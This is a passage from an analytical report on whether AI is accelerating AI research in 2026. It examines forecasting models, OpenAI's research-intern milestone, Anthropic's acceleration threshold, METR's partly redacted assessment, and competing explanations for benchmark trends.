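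Much of the gap between them and Naam could come from how they treat computing power. Research effort includes experiments, which need computing power, as well as staff work. If a fourfold staff uplift raises total effort only 1.3-fold or 1.75-fold, as the two exponents above imply, the loop is 4 to 9 times too weak by the same calculation, which is close to Naam's figure.

This is a strong argument that an explosion hadn't begun by mid-2026, but it is weaker as a forecast, because the loop strengthens as AI does more of the research. Suppose research effort is proportional to *A*^*s*, where *s* is AI's share of the effort, and the number of people stays fixed. Progress accelerates only if *s* × *r* is above 1. If *r* is 1.4, AI's share must exceed about 71 percent. People who expect an explosion should therefore also predict that the loop is several times too weak when AI's share is 15 percent.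 In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that AI's share of the effort is rising quickly.

Naam says he could be wrong. In a research note, METR staff who worked on the Cunningham paper call its calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

### Forecasts built on stages

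Forecasters use these arguments to estimate dates by dividing the automation of research into stages. Seventeen of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up human researchers, then handles parts of projects under their direction, and eventually runs the whole research cycle. The researchers disagreed mainly about what happens after that.

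The AI Futures Project's model uses two milestones on this path. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher can automate all AI research, which also requires research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and interpret the results. The model's final stage is an intelligence explosion, which begins once AI has both coding skill and research taste.

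The milestones are partly definitions and partly assumptions. The project's original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder would need. Nobody knows what time horizon such a system must have, so the estimate depends on an assumed value. If the true requirement is eight times as long as the assumed one, and time horizons double every four months, the automated coder arrives a year later than predicted. The model also depends on an assumption about how quickly taste improves, for which there is even less data.

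In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. A later update in 2026 shortened the project's timelines slightly further.

Davidson's 2023 compute-based model uses a wider interval, from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. It assumes how much effective compute each level requires, then calculates how long investment, better chips and AI's own research would take to supply the difference. The median estimate was 2.9 years, with an 80 percent range of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

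Both models can produce a sudden change in pace without a sudden change in AI. The stages are levels on a rising curve, and most of the disagreement about dates comes from how steep the curve is and how high each level is. In the spring of 2026, with its other settings at their defaults, the AI Futures model gave a date of July 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher if the time horizon doubled every two months, and January 2027 if it doubled every month.

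## How to check a claim that AI is speeding up AI research

Between September and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a milestone in automating AI research. OpenAI's milestone is about what its AI can do, and Anthropic's is about how fast its AI is improving. A company could reach one without the other. For example, if agents did half of the staff's work but every experiment had to wait for chips, the company would have automated a lot of research without speeding it up much.

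### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern and was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-specified research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

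The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so it covers both a system that finishes one in five three-day tasks and one that finishes nineteen in twenty.

Most of OpenAI's September figures measure how much its researchers use agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, reports that agents worked fewer total hours than people in June but 3.1 times as many by mid-August. By then, the median researcher who used coding agents used over $600 worth a day at OpenAI's public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000 worth. But Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that the 3.1 figure counts agents' running time, not discoveries. An agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds a full workday to the total.

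The number of experiments per active experimenter, which also reached a record in August, is closer to a measure of progress. But OpenAI's researchers had more computing power by then, so they would probably have run more experiments anyway. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than these figures.

In November, OpenAI published success rates in a second post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Without human help, they presumably failed at most tasks lasting several days.

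### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its own models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

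At the start of November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In an amended securities filing on November 10, it said it had. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This doesn't show that AI has already doubled the pace of progress. Allowing a company to meet the threshold on expectations alone still makes sense in a safety policy, because it leaves time to prepare.

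Anthropic also has data on how much of its research Claude does. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Anthropic was well below that level in October 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that AI was mainly helping people do research, although employees said it was starting to work more independently on parts of the training process.

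The level of automation measures how much of the work AI does, while the threshold concerns how fast the models improve. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report largely missed this distinction. In its review, METR (2026) objected that the report overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated the research.

### METR's assessment

METR's November assessment of Anthropic is probably the most thorough outside check of such a claim so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR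 used mostly to analyze data. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Summaries can easily omit the limit to well-specified tasks. For example, the summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

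METR based its public estimate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, including scores for unreleased models. It dated each unreleased model from when most employees could use it.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

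The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range in the second row comes from changing the method, for instance the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Most of these alternative methods fit the data about equally well, so the lower end of that range deserves more weight than the 95 percent interval suggests.

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is 1.4 with all developers included but 1.9 for Anthropic alone. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were. In that case, 1.9 is probably too high, because some of the later rise only makes up for the low starting point. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Then 1.4 could understate real progress, because tuning would have made the competitors' earlier models look better than they were.

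The result also depends on the choice of baseline. Progress at Anthropic was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster. METR compared the new pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate. Suppose the average was 15 points a year and the fastest sustained rate was 20. A new pace of 29 points a year would then be 1.9 times the average but only 1.45 times the fastest rate, which is well short of the threshold.

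Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is believable, since the best evidence of a speed-up probably includes details of how the company achieved it. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made the work harder to check.

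Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A better reason to trust the conclusion is that the assessors probably weren't just finding what they expected. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

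*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't evaluate this claim because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, said this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and then said that the speed-up could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

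METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but found that these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so nobody can say whether Anthropic crossed the threshold in July, in October, or not at all.

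### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

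Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, calculates how much AI would have to help researchers to double the pace of progress. Suppose capability used to rise by 10 points a year, 4 from more computing power and 6 from better methods. To reach 20 points a year with the same growth in computing power, better methods would have to contribute 16, or 2.7 times as many as before. Cotra's own estimate is two to three times.

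Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two are equally important and computing power for experiments doesn't grow any faster, finding methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor, the square of the speedup. The easy improvements also run out sooner when progress is faster. Cotra therefore guesses that Anthropic's researchers now need about a tenfold uplift in labor to keep up the doubled pace.

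That is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In its earlier review, METR found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence about risk because it covered too few people, offered answer choices that were too coarse and framed its questions badly. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no".

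It also isn't clear what people mean by "12 times as fast". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* strictly defines the fourfold uplift that staff reported in the spring. It means that Anthropic would be as happy with its current AI as it would be if it had no AI but its employees did everything four times as fast, including thinking and sitting in meetings. The post describes a fourfold uplift by this definition as very unlikely. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast but spends most of the day on other things could honestly answer 12 and still have an uplift below 2.

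Even if both figures are right, large gains for staff become much smaller gains in progress. In the power law that relates uplift to the progress multiplier, an uplift of 12 and a multiplier of 1.8 give an exponent of about 0.24, which is between the 0.19 implied by Anthropic's spring estimate and the 0.40 implied by Greenblatt's.

Measuring how much code a company writes avoids the guesswork of surveys, but it can overstate how much AI speeds up research. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to estimate the uplift at Anthropic from its code output. A commenter on his analysis considers a case in which researchers used to spend half their time on essential work other than coding. Even instant coding would then at most double their useful output. If code output has more than doubled, either AI is speeding up the other work too or some of the extra code is wasted.

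The interviews are more informative about how AI might be speeding up research. One researcher told METR that implementing an idea used to take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments, but with AI they try far more ideas. Others pointed to causes besides AI. According to dprkay, two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. A third researcher's favored explanation appears only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

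### Other explanations for the same scores

The simplest alternative is that Anthropic made one jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and then returned to its old pace. Mowshowitz thinks people could defend this using public models alone, but not after METR added the unreleased ones. The arithmetic supports him, because the old pace was about 15 points a year on Anthropic's index and the new one is about 29, which puts the two lines 7 points apart after six months. Epoch AI's index has roughly 5 points of scatter, so the gap should be detectable if Anthropic's scores scatter by a similar amount.

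A jump followed by a steeper slope is harder to rule out. In dprkay's version, the slope after the jump is 1.63 times the old one. If the steeper slope begins ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give people time to learn to use the model, the ratio is 1.69. A slope 1.63 times the old one is about 25 points a year, compared with 29 in METR's main analysis. With scatter of about 5 points, it would take more than a year of data to distinguish these two slopes.

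METR's finding about computing power doesn't rule out the jump, because it concerns the acceleration as a whole. Mythos Preview may still have been on trend for its training compute. If so, dprkay suggests, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were below trend for theirs.

In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers an alternative explanation, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic have each doubled their pace once, at different times. The best score across the industry began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, mostly because OpenAI sped up and overtook its competitors. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so Anthropic might just have received the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

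As nostalgebraist points out, if the industry had sped up twice, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. AI coding agents weren't good enough to have caused the 2024 speed-up, so it is less obvious that they caused a similar one in 2025.

OpenAI's record is a useful test of this argument. The company already had the gains from reasoning models by 2025, so if AI assistance were now adding much more, its progress should have sped up again. On the ordinary Epoch Capabilities Index, the trend line for reasoning models started at about 137 in September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 eleven months later, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 thirteen months after that. That is about 14 points a year in the first period and 15 in the second, so there is hardly any sign of a second speed-up.

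Shorter periods are too noisy to show a trend. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's best score rose from 155.1 in December 2025 to 161.7 in April 2026, a rate of 18 points a year. Over roughly the next four months, until Astra's release, the rate was about 12 points a year.

This supports nostalgebraist's view, but not decisively. OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours than its researchers until at least June, and a model takes months to build, so Astra may have come too early to show much benefit from them. OpenAI also has better models that it hasn't released, and METR's case against a simple jump at Anthropic depended on unreleased models.

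The timing also fits poorly with nostalgebraist's argument. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the argument holds only if the company expanded its reinforcement learning much later than it adopted the method. That is possible, but outsiders don't have the data to check it.

METR's account is partly compatible with nostalgebraist's, since METR says that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025 and that AI became the main cause later. But if those other factors had continued while AI's contribution grew, the pace should have risen well above twice the old rate. For the pace to stay near twice the old rate, the other factors must have faded about as fast as AI's contribution grew.

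A plausible reason for such a change is that a company gains quickly while it raises the share of its training compute that goes to reinforcement learning, but it can't raise that share above 100 percent. According to dprkay, the share now seems very high and may be impossible to double again. It would still be a coincidence if the two effects balanced exactly, though the scores are noisy enough to hide a moderate imbalance. dprkay thinks Anthropic was going about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

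### Task horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Naam argues that AI is far less capable in real work than on benchmarks. He gives predicted 80 percent horizons that are 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. He also gives a prediction of 26.7 hours, based on the best models as of September, which is 133 and 177 times the internal figures. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

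| 80% time horizon | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| In the company's own work | 12 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Predicted for the same models | 6.6 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Predicted for the best models | 26.7 hours | 26.7 hours |

Much of the disagreement depends on the method of prediction, since the two methods give figures that differ by a factor of about four. Neither figure comes from testing the models on long tasks. Naam converted benchmark scores into time horizons, and METR considered its own horizon measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

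OpenAI's figures are consistent with each other. If agents succeed at 80 percent of 12-minute tasks and 46 percent of tasks of about three hours, their 50 percent time horizon is a little over two hours on the curve METR uses. Their success rate falls with task length almost exactly as fast as Claude Opus 4.6's did on METR's tasks. So OpenAI's internal tasks seem to be harder than METR's at every length, by a roughly constant factor.

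A two-hour horizon is also close to what METR originally measured for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. By this comparison, AI's performance in real research is about 14 months behind its performance on benchmarks. The factor of 33 gives a similar estimate. At the 89-day doubling time METR found for the period since 2024, a 33-fold increase takes about 15 months, which is a substantial delay but a far less dramatic one than "33 times" suggests.

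The same curve offers a rough check on whether the research intern exists. Extended to tasks that take a person three eight-hour days, it gives an agent working alone a success rate of about 20 percent. These tasks are much longer than the ones used to fit the curve, and OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, which should raise the success rate. On these figures, the intern exists, but it would usually fail at tasks this long on its own.

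Even if all the numbers are correct, the two kinds of horizon measure slightly different things. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, while a company may count the time its own staff would need. If staff work four times as fast as newcomers because they already know the code, a task that takes them one hour would count as four hours on METR's scale. That difference alone would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about 8-fold. A modest share of impossible tasks could account for the rest.

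Another difference is that METR's original tasks have clear goals and automatic checks. Naam argues that this favors tasks that are cleaner than real work, even within computer science. An agent's code may pass every test and still be useless to a researcher because it is too slow or solves the wrong problem. METR's newer tasks address some of this. To the extent that messiness explains the gap, Naam is right that benchmark horizons overstate how much research AI can do alone.

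The slow growth of OpenAI's internal horizon from June to October is a more serious challenge to the benchmarks, but the internal tasks can change as the models improve. Suppose researchers gave agents only easy one-hour tasks in June, and the agents completed 80 percent of them. By October, the researchers trusted the agents with equal numbers of easy and hard one-hour tasks, and the agents completed 90 percent of the easy ones and 60 percent of the hard ones. The overall success rate would have fallen to 75 percent even though the agents had improved.

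The opposite could also happen if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents did badly. Either way, internal success rates are better evidence of how useful agents are at OpenAI now, while a fixed set of tasks better measures how fast the agents improve.

Naam's data and METR's assessment cover different companies and different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't tell whether its internal horizons are longer than OpenAI's. His figures are a bigger problem for forecasts that use benchmark horizons to predict when AI will automate research. If a forecast requires AI to reach a certain horizon on real work, a 33-fold gap delays the date by more than a year, and by much longer if internal horizons keep growing slowly.

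### Data that would separate the explanations

The explanations for Anthropic's scores predict different things about the next models.

| Explanation | Anthropic's pace from now on | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| One jump with Mythos | About 15 points a year | No change |
| Jump and a steeper slope | About 25 points a year | Depends on the cause of the steeper slope |
| Late gain from reasoning models | About 29 points a year, until the gain runs out | No second speed-up at OpenAI |
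| AI speeds up research more and more | Above 29 points a year and rising | A speed-up as their use of AI grows |

An evaluator can't quickly tell the last two explanations apart. If AI assistance steadily raised Anthropic's pace from 29 points a year to 43.5 over the next twelve months, its best model would be less than 2 points above the constant-pace line after six months. The gap would take about ten months to reach 5 points, roughly the size of the scatter. Scores for unreleased models would help because they show progress earlier than public releases. OpenAI and Anthropic each have their own version of the index, so to compare the two companies, an evaluator would have to test both companies' models on the same version.

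Trends can't show directly whether AI is the cause, but an experiment could. A company could take a hundred research ideas of similar promise, randomly assign half of them to teams that use only last year's models, and count the validated improvements each group produced. Every team would need the same amount of computing power, because otherwise the teams with better AI might run more experiments by taking chips from the others. Few companies would want to slow down half of their research for several months, but even a small trial would be more informative than a poll.

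To measure time horizons on internal work, OpenAI or Google could save a random sample of the tasks that researchers gave to agents in one month, then run several generations of models on them in the same software. People who know the code would estimate how long each task would take a person, and others would mark the impossible ones. If the horizon on this fixed sample still grew much more slowly than on METR's tasks, Naam would be right about the horizon's growth as well as its level.

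The part of METR's assessment that Anthropic redacted contains some of the most useful evidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report. A second evaluator could also read it under the same confidentiality terms as METR and give its own estimate of how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Anthropic could commit now to publishing the redacted details after a year or two, since they will lose their commercial value as methods change.
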